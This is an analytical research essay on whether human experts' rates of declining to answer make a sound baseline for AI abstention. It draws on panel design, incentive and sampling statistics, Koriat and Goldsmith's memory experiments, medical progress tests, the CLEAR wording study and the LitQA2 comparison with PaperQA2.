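Matching questions to an expert's specialty also affects how often she abstains. A virologist might decline 10 percent of questions within her specialty and 50 percent of those outside it. If the test-makers send her only matched questions, her abstention rate is 10 percent. If they give her a general virology test on which a fifth of the questions fall within her specialty, it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50, or 42 percent. The fourfold difference comes from the choice of questions, since her knowledge and caution are the same in both cases.

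Matching also reduces the number of people who see each question. If only one or two panelists work on a given virus, and one of them declines a question about it, nobody can tell whether the question was unusually hard or that person was unusually cautious. The stricter version of the argument, in which the model should decline the same questions as the experts, depends on that distinction. An unmatched panel provides more people per question, but most of them are working outside their field.

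### Volunteers, pay and effort

Experts who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared AI-generated survey answers with those of six unpaid cybersecurity professionals recruited through professional networks. Such volunteers may be more engaged or less busy than their colleagues, and either trait could affect how readily they admit ignorance. A larger panel recruited the same way would share any such bias.

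Researchers need the experts they recruit to make an effort. The ABC-Bench participants seem to have done so, spending 175 hours on 36 submissions, or just under five hours each. Their pay depended on "reasonable effort", not on their score, and came to $40 an hour if they used the full five hours. Liu and colleagues still think they could have improved the panel's performance by giving feedback after the first task, so that participants would spend less time on background research and more on checking their work. DeepFact paid about $30 an hour on average, and only to specialists who passed a hidden quality check.

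*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, treats strong incentives as part of a good baseline. One of its sample answers describes a hypothetical panel paid $200 an hour, plus $50 for a score above 60 percent, $100 above 70 and $200 above 80. This is sensible for a test of accuracy but would spoil the measurement in a test that allows abstention. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so an expert who wants the money should never decline to answer.

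A flat fee avoids that distortion but leaves the penalty for a wrong answer undefined. One participant may guess freely because nothing is at stake, while another may decline any question they are unsure about out of professional habit. Researchers who want a meaningful abstention rate would have to pay for right answers, deduct for wrong ones, and tell the experts both amounts in advance.

### Help from AI

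A human baseline is supposed to measure people working without AI, which has become hard to guarantee. Zhang and colleagues ran a control group of novices who could search the internet but not use language models. Participants had to switch to Google's "Web" tab to keep AI summaries out of their search results. The researchers logged every use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely, partly because most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for doing well. A bonus might have made them try harder, but it would also have given them a reason to cheat.

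Even a few experts secretly using AI could distort the baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices without AI scored 5.1 percent and novices with it scored 27.7 percent. If one expert in five secretly gained as much from AI as those novices did, the experts' average would rise by about 4.5 points, a fifth of their actual score. Their abstention rate would probably fall as well, because experts who would otherwise have given up would have an answer to submit. Researchers who judged a model against that rate would be comparing it partly with another model's tendency to answer.

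Forbidding AI can also have drawbacks. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) studied online workers in the early days of chatbots and found that work done with AI was good but uniform. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the workers' summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A specialist who uses AI every day is also not working normally when the test forbids it, and may decline a question that they could answer in a few minutes at the office.

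### Questions chosen for their difficulty

GPQA selected questions that skilled non-experts failed, which lowers the non-experts' score for reasons that have little to do with their knowledge. Suppose test-makers write 100 draft questions, each of which a skilled outsider has an even chance of answering correctly, and keep only those the outsider gets wrong. About 50 questions remain, and the outsider's recorded score on them is zero. On a fresh set of equally hard questions, the same person would get about half right. A real selection process is less crude and uses more people, but it biases the score in the same direction.

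Discarding the questions that specialists find easy lowers experts' accuracy on a test and raises their abstention rate. The effect on abstention matters more. Suppose experts have, on average, a 22 percent chance of being right on the remaining questions, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. The abstention threshold is then 50 percent, and a sensible expert would decline most of the test. An expert who declined 80 percent of these questions would not necessarily be timid, and might decline only one question in twenty during an ordinary week at work.

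### Mean, best or pooled expert

Researchers also have to choose which expert the baseline represents, because that choice can change whether AI appears to have overtaken humans. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, invited about forty mathematics students and specialists to a competition. They formed eight teams, which had internet access and four and a half hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model, beat the average team but scored below all the teams combined.

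An average can also be far from every individual expert's score. The 12 experts on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task averaged 33 percent. Two models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 75 and 76 percent and outscored 7 and 11 of the experts respectively, so four experts must have scored about 75 percent. The last expert apparently got full marks, because even a model with a perfect score outscored only 11. To produce the 33 percent average, the other seven must have scored roughly zero, and the published standard error fits that pattern.

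More than half of these experts got almost nothing right, and the rest did well or perfectly, although all of them had passed the same résumé check. This casts some doubt on the first premise, that equally qualified people behave alike. These results concern accuracy, and abstention might vary less. But experts with such different chances of success should decline to answer at different rates if they know their own chances.

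Using the best expert's score as the baseline, as TasteVal does, creates a different problem because that score is likely to rise with the number of people who take part. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 2 people will on average score 8 points above the mean, the best of 9 will score 22 above, and the best of 25 will score 29 above. Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

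Pooling works for accuracy because a question counts as solved if any expert solves it. With abstention, there is no obvious way to combine one expert's answer with another's "I don't know". Suppose nine experts each decline 20 percent of the questions, independently of one another. The mean abstention rate is 20 percent, but the panel's rate is 2 percent if it declines only when a majority of its members do, and 87 percent if it declines when any member does. Real experts tend to find the same questions hard, which would bring these figures closer together, but a researcher would still have to justify choosing one as the standard for a model.

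### How little a small panel can establish

All these problems would remain even with a thousand experts. Real panels often have closer to ten people, such as the nine who took LitQA2, which adds sampling error.

Suppose nine experts decline an average of 20 percent of the questions, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average of the wider population is

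*mean ± t × s/√n*

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of experts, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small sample. For nine people *t* is 2.306, so the margin is 2.306 × 15/3, or about 11.5 points. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere from 8.5 to 31.5 percent. More experts narrow the interval, but slowly.

| Experts | Margin around the mean |
|---|---|
| 9 | ±11.5 points |
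| 20 | ±7.0 points |
| 37 | ±5.0 points |
| 99 | ±3.0 points |

A model that declines 10 percent of the questions and one that declines 30 percent both fall inside the interval for nine experts, but those rates can reflect very different attitudes to error. For the test-taker in the previous section's error–coverage table, declining 10 percent implied a penalty between 0.25 and 1.5 points for a wrong answer, and declining 30 percent would imply one between 1.5 and 4. The panel therefore can't distinguish someone who thinks an error is a quarter as bad as a right answer is good from someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

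Part of the variation in how often experts decline questions is noise, because each expert sees a limited number of them. An expert who would decline 20 percent of questions in the long run, but sees only 20, will decline between one and seven about 95 percent of the time. The measured rate could therefore easily be as low as 5 percent or as high as 35 percent. Short tests are easier for busy specialists to fit in, but they make each person's measured rate less reliable.

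Estimates are least precise for single questions. If four of nine experts decline a question, the 95 percent interval for the share of all such experts who would decline it runs from 14 to 79 percent. A panel of nine is therefore too small to show whether most experts in the field would answer that question or decline it.

This table uses the ABC-Bench panels to show how wide the intervals get with real data. The intervals were calculated by applying the same formula to the published means and standard errors. They are rough because the formula assumes that scores cluster around the mean.

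| Task | Experts | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 33% | 7–59% |
| Evading screening | 13 | 22% | 7–37% |
| Liquid-handling robot | 9 | 20% | 0–41% |

### What the reporting standards ask for

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They used measurement theory to develop a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then applied it to all 115. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough for robust comparisons between people and models, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance based on such baselines. Researchers can also use the checklist to plan a new baseline.

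STREAM turned several of these recommendations into requirements for developers' reports. It has 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 outside experts, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Developers have to describe the human participants and their test, give the scores, and state the time limit and the resources allowed. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty, an account of what motivated the participants, and the time they spent on a typical question.

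STREAM cites Wei and colleagues' advice to choose the panel's size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people are needed to detect a difference of a given size. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between a model's abstention rate and the experts' average requires about 20 experts, while a 5-point gap requires about 73. STREAM also follows Wei and colleagues on biased recruitment, adapting the test interface to people, and disclosing when the human participants took a shortened test.

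None of STREAM's 28 criteria, and none of the recommendations it credits to Wei and colleagues, covers reporting how often the experts declined to answer. The closest requirement is that developers should disclose how far the models' refusals affected the results, for example by giving the number of questions a model refused. Most such refusals are on safety grounds and are not abstentions. A developer could therefore meet every criterion on human baselines without reporting that the experts had left, say, a third of the questions blank.

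Researchers can lose information about abstention when they choose which results to analyze. Liu and colleagues excluded two incomplete human submissions and the samples that models refused. Both choices are reasonable in a study of capability, but an expert who runs out of ideas after four hours and submits half a script has come close to abstaining, and the published averages don't reflect this.

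### Whether an imperfect baseline is better than none

Defenders of human baselines can reply that every measurement has faults, and that having no human baseline is worse. STREAM points out that without one, developers may compare their model only with other models. Each new system then looks only slightly more capable than the last, and readers can lose sight of how capable the systems have all become. Specialists are also expensive, so requiring a panel of a hundred would leave most tests with no experts.

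The reply is persuasive about accuracy. On all three ABC-Bench tasks, even the lowest published model score is above the top of the experts' interval, so the small panels don't undermine the claim that the models did better on this test. The coding format is a bigger worry, but Liu and colleagues allow for it by claiming only that models match or exceed many members of a group expected to do well. Any error is also likely to favor the models, because poor motivation and unfamiliar tools make experts look worse than they are. STREAM warns that this can lead developers to overstate a model's risk, though in a test for dangerous capabilities that is at least the more cautious mistake.

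Errors in an abstention baseline, by contrast, matter in both directions. If the experts' measured abstention rate is too high, a model that follows it will withhold answers people could have used, and if the rate is too low, the model will guess. Low motivation could produce either error, since a bored expert may give up early or click through the options. The differences that matter are also smaller: a 40-point gap in accuracy is still clear with a 20-point margin of error, but a developer deciding whether a model declines too often may be looking at a gap of 5 or 10 points.

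Once experts are taking part in a study, researchers could collect better data on abstention with little extra effort. A virologist who has spent 20 minutes on a question could record in a few seconds whether she would have declined it at work and how likely she thinks her answer is to be right. If researchers published these responses for each question, along with the number of experts who saw it, readers could work out how far the panel agreed.

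## What an expert's "I don't know" measures

A virologist who declines to answer a question may have no idea of the answer, or she may have a fairly good idea but not think it good enough to submit. The record shows an abstention either way. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, found a way to tell these cases apart. The two psychologists were interested in witnesses, who swear to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth, and must decide question by question whether to answer or say "I don't remember".

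### Monitoring and the cut-off

In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, someone who is free to decline first thinks of her best candidate answer. She then judges how likely it is to be right, a step they call monitoring, and answers only if her estimate reaches a personal cut-off, or criterion. The cut-off depends on what she thinks she would gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. If the test states a penalty, the abstention threshold is the cut-off with the best expected score, but she may use a different one.

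Three hypothetical experts face the same 100 questions, and each knows exactly how likely they are to get each one right. Experts A and B have the same knowledge. For both, the questions fall into five groups of 20, with chances of 95, 80, 65, 45 and 25 percent. A answers whenever the chance is at least 40 percent, and B only when it is at least 75 percent. Expert C uses the same cut-off as A but knows less, with an 80 percent chance on 20 questions, 60 percent on another 20 and 25 percent on the remaining 60.

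| Expert | Cut-off | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Right if forced to answer all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 | 57 | 23 | 34 | 62 |
| B | 75% | 60 | 35 | 5 | 30 | 62 |
| C | 40% | 60 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 43 |

B declines three times as many questions as A but knows no less. B and C abstain at the same rate, and only forcing them to answer shows that B knows far more than C.

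The scores also show that a penalty does little to control how often experts abstain. With a penalty of 1, the best cut-off is 50 percent, which would earn 36 points. A scores 2 points less than that and B scores 6 points less, although their abstention rates differ by 40 percentage points. Even experts who care about their score therefore have little reason to converge on a common rate.

### The Haifa experiments

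Koriat and Goldsmith tested the account on 71 students at the University of Haifa, using 60 general-knowledge questions such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half the students wrote their own answers and the rest chose among five options. In the first round everyone had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second round they took the same test but could skip questions. Students gained a shekel for each right answer. For each wrong answer, one group lost a shekel and the other lost ten.

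Their vocabulary differs from the one used here. What they call accuracy is precision, and what they call quantity is accuracy.

| Round | Accuracy, written answers | Precision, written answers | Accuracy, five options | Precision, five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 46.7% | 46.7% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| May skip, penalty 1 | 38.0% | 76.4% | 47.3% | 84.4% |
| May skip, penalty 10 | 38.5% | 88.1% | 43.6% | 91.1% |

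The option to skip raised precision a great deal but led students to give fewer right answers. The effect of the larger penalty is harder to see in the table because the students who faced it happened to know more. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised precision from 81.4 to 88.7 percent and lowered accuracy from 44.6 to 39.1 percent.

They also estimated each student's cut-off as the confidence level, among those the student had used, that correctly predicted the most decisions to answer or skip. On average, a single cut-off per student predicted 92 percent of these decisions. The average cut-off was 61 percent under the small penalty and 84 percent under the large one. The abstention thresholds for those penalties are 50 and 91 percent, so the students raised their cut-offs for the larger penalty, but not by enough. They seem to have been too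 cautious under the small penalty and too bold under the large one. The method gives an upper limit for each cut-off, so it may exaggerate their caution but not their boldness.

A second experiment varied monitoring instead. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The average cut-off was similar for both kinds, at 68 and 63 percent. The option to skip raised precision from 28 to 75 percent on the ordinary questions, but only from 12 to 21 percent on the misleading ones. At that precision, with a penalty of 1, the students would have done better to skip every misleading question.

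The misleading questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore assembled a set of ordinary and very hard questions on which students who were forced to answer got 11 percent right, about the same as on the misleading set. Precision on this new set still rose to 63 percent. The students knew equally little about both sets, but on the new one they could tell which of their answers to trust.

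These were undergraduates answering trivia, which is rather different from a specialist answering after half an hour of searching the literature. Evidence from people closer to the specialist's situation comes mostly from medical exams.

### Exams with a "don't know" option

Medical schools in several countries regularly give students in every year a progress test that covers what a graduate should know. First-year students can't answer most of the questions, so many of these tests include a "don't know" option and deduct points for wrong answers. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* reports that the Dutch test deducts 1/(*k* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *k* options, which is 1 point for two options and a quarter of a point for five.

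Putting that penalty into the threshold formula gives

*λ/(1 + λ) = [1/(k − 1)] / [k/(k − 1)] = 1/k*

The threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess, and a test-taker's best answer is always at least that likely to be right, so declining never raises the expected score under these rules. If the test-taker has any reason to prefer one option, declining lowers it. Someone who declines anyway may dislike risk, underrate her knowledge, or think admitting ignorance is more honest.

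Radiologists in training often decline to answer under such rules. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, ran an experiment during a regular test taken by 337 of the 379 radiology residents in the Netherlands. All were qualified doctors, on average a little over two years into five years of specialist training. They first answered about 100 true-or-false statements with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and then a similar set without either. On average, one half of the sample chose "don't know" on 26 percent of the statements (standard deviation 19 points) and the other half on 30 percent (standard deviation 20 points).

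Much of that variation reflects knowledge, since beginners decline more. But training length, knowledge, gender and test version together explained only 51 percent of the variation in "don't know" use. The rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points among residents alike in all four respects. Part of this must be measurement error, because 100 true-or-false statements measure knowledge only roughly. Even so, the result counts against the argument's first premise, which implies that equally qualified people would decline about as often.

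Ravesloot and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether answering "don't know" distorted test scores. They measured knowledge by scores on the half of the test without that option. After allowing for background, knowledge explained 27 percent of the variation in scores on the other half, and how often people answered "don't know" explained a further 8 percent. At equal knowledge and training, answering "don't know" to ten more statements in every hundred was associated with a score 3.9 points lower for men and 2.5 points lower for women.

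These losses give a rough estimate of how often the residents would have been right about the statements they declined. With a penalty of 1, answering a statement instead of declining it changes the expected score by 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of answering correctly. A loss of 0.39 points per declined statement implies a *p* of about 70 percent, and a loss of 0.25 implies about 63 percent. Both figures are probably too high, since some of the loss must reflect gaps in knowledge that the other half of the test missed. But if the residents had declined only when they had no idea, the loss would have been close to zero.

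*The progress test of medicine*, an account of the Dutch test for medical students, describes a more direct check, in which students who chose the question mark, the test's "don't know" option, also had to mark the answer they thought most likely. Counting those marked answers raised the percentage of correct answers, so some of the students who said they didn't know had partial knowledge.

The Dutch schools later created a much larger natural experiment when they replaced the same test with a computer-adaptive version that has no question mark option. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) followed 5,914 students through the change in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered tended to do better on the new one. In the first year of study, a student who used the question mark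 one standard deviation more than classmates scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. By the fifth year, the advantage had shrunk to 0.22.

For some fifth-year students, the relationship was the opposite of the average. One group of 236 rarely used the question mark, and their scores fell from 0.33 standard deviations above average on the old test to 0.10 below average on the new one. Van Wijk and colleagues suspect that these students had learned to use the question mark strategically, though they had no data on the students' motives. They think this is more likely than an improvement in self-knowledge, and cite an earlier study in which students' judgments of their own accuracy got worse over time. If they are right, experience can change how often people decline to answer without making them better judges of what they know.

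### Penalties and temperament

*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, from a Portuguese medical school, notes that response rates are usually close to 100 percent on exams that don't penalize wrong answers. In an earlier experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer, and a quarter of them made no errors.

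People also respond differently to the same penalty. The best-studied example is the difference between men and women, which allows a comparison of groups with equal knowledge but different cut-offs. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, an experiment with practice questions from an American history exam, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for errors, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. The women knew as much as the men and were as confident, so in Koriat and Goldsmith's terms the difference lay in the cut-off. Attitudes to risk, measured separately, explained less than half of the difference. In *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, however, Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that risk aversion was the main factor in about 10,000 mathematics tests where half of the questions gave a point for skipping.

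Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance test in 2015. Before the change, women skipped considerably more questions than men. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the change reduced this difference. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. This is good evidence about high stakes, because the candidates were competing for university places. It also suggests that a high cut-off for answering most disadvantages the people who know the most. Ravesloot and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiology residents, where declining to answer disadvantaged the more knowledgeable slightly more.

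A person's cut-off can vary by subject. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, based on Turkey's university admissions test, found that women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track but not significantly more in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A biochemist might similarly answer freely about enzymes but become cautious about statistics, even where her chances of being right are equal.

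Differences between individuals affect an expert panel's baseline more than the balance of men and women does. Among the radiology residents, women used "don't know" 3 points more than men with equal knowledge and training, compared with a 14-point spread among otherwise similar residents. Having three or four unusually cautious people on a panel of nine would distort the baseline more than making the panel all female or all male.

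### Whether a model's abstention is the same act

Koriat and Goldsmith's scheme fits a language model fairly well on the surface. A model can produce a best answer, a confidence rating and a decision to answer or decline, and researchers can force it to answer, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. But people also decline for several reasons besides confidence and stakes, and models decline for other reasons.

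Professional training affects how often an expert says "I don't know." *The progress test of medicine* defends the question mark option, even though students who use it lose some right answers, because students need to learn that they cannot know everything. The Portuguese authors likewise consider recognizing one's ignorance a desirable habit in a future doctor. A physician's readiness to say "I don't know" is therefore partly a professional virtue that her teachers cultivated. Concern for her reputation can also make her more or less likely to say it. In front of colleagues, she may decline to avoid an embarrassing mistake, or guess because ignorance in her own specialty would be more embarrassing. A model has no colleagues, and its tendency to decline comes largely from how its developer trained it, often on tests that reward guessing. A physician and a model may therefore both decline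 20 percent of a test for different reasons, such as years of clinical supervision for the physician and a change in the training objective for the model.

#### Giving up

Experts also stop because they are tired or have run out of time. BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, asks for short facts that are very hard to find on the web but easy to check. The people who wrote the questions also tried to solve one another's, without help from AI, and could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 888 of 1,255, or 71 percent. They answered the other 367, and 317 of those answers matched the key. Their coverage was therefore 29 percent, their precision 86 percent and their accuracy 25 percent.

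The 71 percent depends heavily on the solvers having two hours, even though it looks like an abstention rate. They lacked time or patience, and with four hours they would presumably have found more of the answers without knowing more at the start or changing their attitude to error. Requiring them to answer every question would not have revealed much either, because someone who has not found an obscure name is unlikely to guess it.

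Koriat and Goldsmith mention that people stop searching their memory when more effort seems futile, but their model starts after the search, when a person already has a best candidate answer. On a research question, the decision to stop searching comes first, and it depends on what the search costs. If finding an answer is worth $50 and another hour of searching has a 20 percent chance of finding it, that hour is worth $10. A specialist who charges $100 an hour should stop, and an AI system that costs $2 an hour should continue, even if both are equally knowledgeable and equally averse to mistakes.

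A developer may cap a model's searches or the length of its reasoning, and a model that reaches the cap may return no answer. This resembles an expert running out of time, except that the developer can raise the cap and rerun the model. Both kinds of limit affect abstention rates, but two hours of an expert's time can't be converted into fifty searches by a model.

#### Refusals and repeated attempts

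On a multiple-choice test, a safety refusal can be mistaken for an abstention. A model that would refuse a virology question in conversation might choose "I don't know" on the test. If it declines 30 of 100 questions and 12 of those are safety refusals, its abstention rate is 18 out of the remaining 88, or about 20 percent, rather than 30 percent. Forcing the model to answer can help identify the 12, because it will usually guess if it only lacked knowledge but will often refuse again if it declined for safety reasons.

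An expert usually attempts a question once, and her best candidate answer is fairly stable. When Koriat and Goldsmith's students took the same test twice, only about 1 percent of their answers changed. A developer can run a model on the same question repeatedly, and because a model's output is normally somewhat random, it may answer on one run and decline on the next.

Whoever designs the test then has to decide what counts as declining when a model's runs disagree. If a model declines a question on 40 percent of its runs, independently each time, the chance that it declines on all five of five runs is 0.4⁵, or 1 percent, so a user who keeps asking will almost certainly get an answer. If the system instead answers only when all five runs give an answer, it will decline 92 percent of the time. BrowseComp's developers gave their research agent up to 64 attempts at each question, while no human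 solver had 64 two-hour attempts. Choosing among the agent's answers made it considerably more accurate than it was with a single attempt.

### The wording of the option

Small changes in how a test words its option to decline can have large effects on models. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, two from licensing and entrance exams and one from difficult real cases in a medical journal, where the question is what the doctor should do next. In the main experiment, they replaced the correct option with an option to decline, so every remaining treatment or diagnosis was wrong. They worded the new option as "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

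With three wrong options present, GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, chose "None of the above" in just over half of the journal cases. It chose "I don't know" in 25 percent and "I need assistance" in 20 percent. A model picking at random among the four options would have declined 25 percent of the time under any wording. Averaged over all 17 models, the three wordings ranked in the same order on all three sets of questions. Even in the easiest version of the task, with only one wrong option to reject, models chose "I need assistance" least often, at 36 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

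Guo and colleagues treat the three options as different wordings of the same decision, since each avoids a wrong answer. They attribute the pattern to models' reluctance to give up authority. A less psychological explanation for some of it is that the options differ in meaning as well as tone, so some variation between them would be reasonable. "None of the above" is a definite answer, and in this experiment it was the correct one. Someone who has ruled out every other option knows that it is true and would understate her knowledge by choosing "I don't know". Choosing "I need assistance" means deferring to someone else, and a model may have no reason to think that anyone is there to help.

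That explanation doesn't excuse the wrong answers. When "I don't know" was the only way to decline, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong option in three out of four journal cases. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another experiment, in which the models were told to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out the other options and "I don't know" if they were too unsure to decide. On the journal cases, the models chose a wrong option 71 percent of the time and "I don't know" 5 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1 percent of cases on every set.

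Adding "I don't know" to the list changed how models chose among the other options, even when they rarely picked it. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong choices rose 3 points on the journal cases and fell 2 points on the American licensing questions. When Guo and colleagues told it to reason step by step before answering, the rate instead fell 6 points on the journal cases and rose 7 points on the licensing questions. Only 4 of the 17 models responded as one would expect, by moving some of their choices to "I don't know". A model that declined whenever a stable confidence judgment fell below a fixed cut-off would not produce this pattern. At least for these models, the rate of declining depended too much on the prompt to be treated as a property of the model.

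The experiment had no human participants, so nobody knows how far doctors would have shifted between the same three wordings. The questions also didn't state a penalty, so the models could assume that guessing carried none. People do react to the format of a test. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared ordinary negative marking with a format in which students cross out the options they think are wrong. With the second format, the share of students who left at least one question blank fell by 28 percent on average. Students could now show partial knowledge, and fewer of them had to choose between a risky answer and none.

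LitQA2 words its fifth option differently again, as "Insufficient information to answer this question". A biologist who can't find the paper might hesitate to choose it because it seems to imply that the question is faulty. An evaluator who compares how often biologists and a model choose this option is assuming that both interpret it the same way.

### What a matched test would need

The argument's third premise is that experts and models face the same choice, which test designers can partly ensure. Most simply, both should see the same questions with the same options. It would help to split the option to decline into "I don't know the answer" and "Nobody could determine the answer from this." Given Guo and colleagues' results, researchers should also test the models with several wordings, and preferably try these on a few of the experts too.

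The test should tell both the experts and the model the penalty for a wrong answer and what a declined question earns. Experts can gain or lose money on their answers, but a model has only the instructions to go by, so researchers need to check that it declines more often when the stated penalty rises. If declining earns nothing, neither the experts nor the model should believe that a colleague will answer the question instead.

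Human experts and AI systems need the same information and tools, including access to papers and search engines. Time is harder to equalize, since a person and a program can do different amounts of work in an hour. Researchers can at least set both time limits in advance, report how often each side ran out of time, and count those cases separately from decisions to withhold an answer. Safety refusals also need a separate category. Before testing, researchers should decide how many times each model may attempt a question and how to combine its attempts into one response.

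The most informative addition is forced answering, in which the expert and the model would each give their best answer to the questions they had declined and rate their confidence in every answer, including those they had volunteered. The Dutch students marked their most likely option after choosing the question mark, so forced answering is feasible in a real exam. Koriat and Goldsmith used such answers and ratings to draw a quantity–accuracy profile, which plots the accuracy and precision a person would reach at every possible cut-off. Profiles of the expert and the model would show whether one still did better when both used the same cut-off. Their actual decisions to answer or decline would show which cut-offs they had used.

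The order of the rounds also matters. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who had already gone through the forced round used an average cut-off of 75 percent when they could skip, against 56 percent for those who had not, although the gap was clear only on the misleading questions. It is safer to let people decline first and ask for a guess afterwards, and to use the same order with the model. Temperament also affects confidence ratings. Van Wijk and colleagues recommend scoring based on stated certainty when an exam is meant to assess self-knowledge, but they caution that people who dislike risk tend to understate their confidence in answers that are very likely right. Researchers would have to check the ratings against the results before relying on them.

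Such a test could change an evaluator's mind about whether a model is reckless. Suppose that, with a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, an expert declines 40 of 100 questions and a model declines only 15. In the forced round, the expert gets 24 of her 40 withheld answers right and the model gets 3 of its 15. She would have gained 8 points by answering, while the model avoided losing 9 by declining. The evaluator then finds that 15 of the 25 answers the model volunteered with the least confidence were right. If the model had withheld those as well to match the expert's rate, it would have scored 5 points less.

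## Tests that gave experts and AI the same option to abstain

The LitQA2 study is the best-known case in which human experts and an AI system could decline the same specialist questions. Skarlinski and colleagues sent nine biologists 20-question quizzes and allowed up to a week for each one. The biologists could use any search tool and any journals their institutions subscribed to. The researchers asked them not to use ChatGPT or similar tools but could not enforce this. PaperQA2, the AI system, went through all the questions three times, using about 14.5 papers per question.

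The nine biologists gave 266 answers across 248 questions, so nearly every question had only one expert's response. This is enough to compare average scores, but not to show which questions experts in general would decline. LitQA2 can therefore test only the looser version of the argument, that a model should abstain about as often as experts do.

In a later round of quizzes, several biologists scored above 90 percent on sets of questions where earlier scores had averaged 66.3 percent. Websites had copied some of the questions from GitHub and Google had indexed the copies, so an ordinary search brought up the answers. Skarlinski and colleagues threw out the affected results. The leak did not affect PaperQA2, which doesn't search with Google. The experts and the AI therefore had only roughly the same tools, and a leak like this could remove an expert's need to abstain within a few months,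 even if the expert had learned no more biology.

### The penalty at which experts and PaperQA2 tie

The experts' precision was 73.8 percent and their accuracy 67.7 percent, so they answered about 92 percent of the questions (67.7/73.8) and declined about 8 percent. PaperQA2 declined 21.9 percent.

The 92 percent is approximate because it comes from dividing the experts' average accuracy by their average precision. Suppose one expert answers every question with 60 percent precision, and a second answers half of them with 90 percent precision. Their average accuracy is 52.5 percent and their average precision is 75 percent, so dividing gives a coverage of 70 percent, but their true average coverage is 75 percent. The LitQA2 figure could therefore be off by a few points.

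With that caveat, the results per 100 questions were as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7 | 24.0 | 8.3 | 67.7 | 43.7 |
| PaperQA2 | 66.0 | 12.1 | 21.9 | 66.0 | 53.9 |

The experts are slightly ahead if wrong answers cost nothing, and PaperQA2 is 10 points ahead if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. The two scores are equal when

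*67.7 − 24.0λ = 66.0 − 12.1λ*

which gives λ = 1.7/11.9, or about 0.14. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right one does good should prefer PaperQA2's record. Most scientists looking up a fact for an experiment would presumably qualify.

Two decimal places greatly overstate the precision of the break-even point, because it depends on a 1.7-point difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant. With nine experts and a standard deviation of 11.9 points, the 95 percent interval for their average accuracy runs from about 59 to 77 percent. At the top of that interval, with the gap in wrong answers unchanged, the break-even penalty would be about 0.9, while at the bottom PaperQA2 would outscore the experts at every penalty.

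The evidence for a difference in precision is stronger. Skarlinski and colleagues tested it by comparing nine people with three runs of one program. The program's small spread of 1.1 points measures only variation between runs and doesn't account for chance in which questions were on the test. A rough calculation that treats every answer as an independent draw still puts the gap at about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

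PaperQA2 may be less precise on questions its developers hadn't seen. They did most of the engineering with the first 147 questions, then wrote 101 more to check that they had not tuned the system to the test. Accuracy hardly changed on the new questions, but precision fell by about ten points with each of the three language models they tried in the system. With GPT-4-Turbo, precision fell from 91.3 to 81.8 percent, while the share of questions the system declined fell from about 29 to 22 percent. The new questions may have been harder for people too, but the experts' 73.8 percent can't show this because it covers both sets together. Even so, PaperQA2's lead over the experts on unseen questions is probably nearer 8 points than 11.

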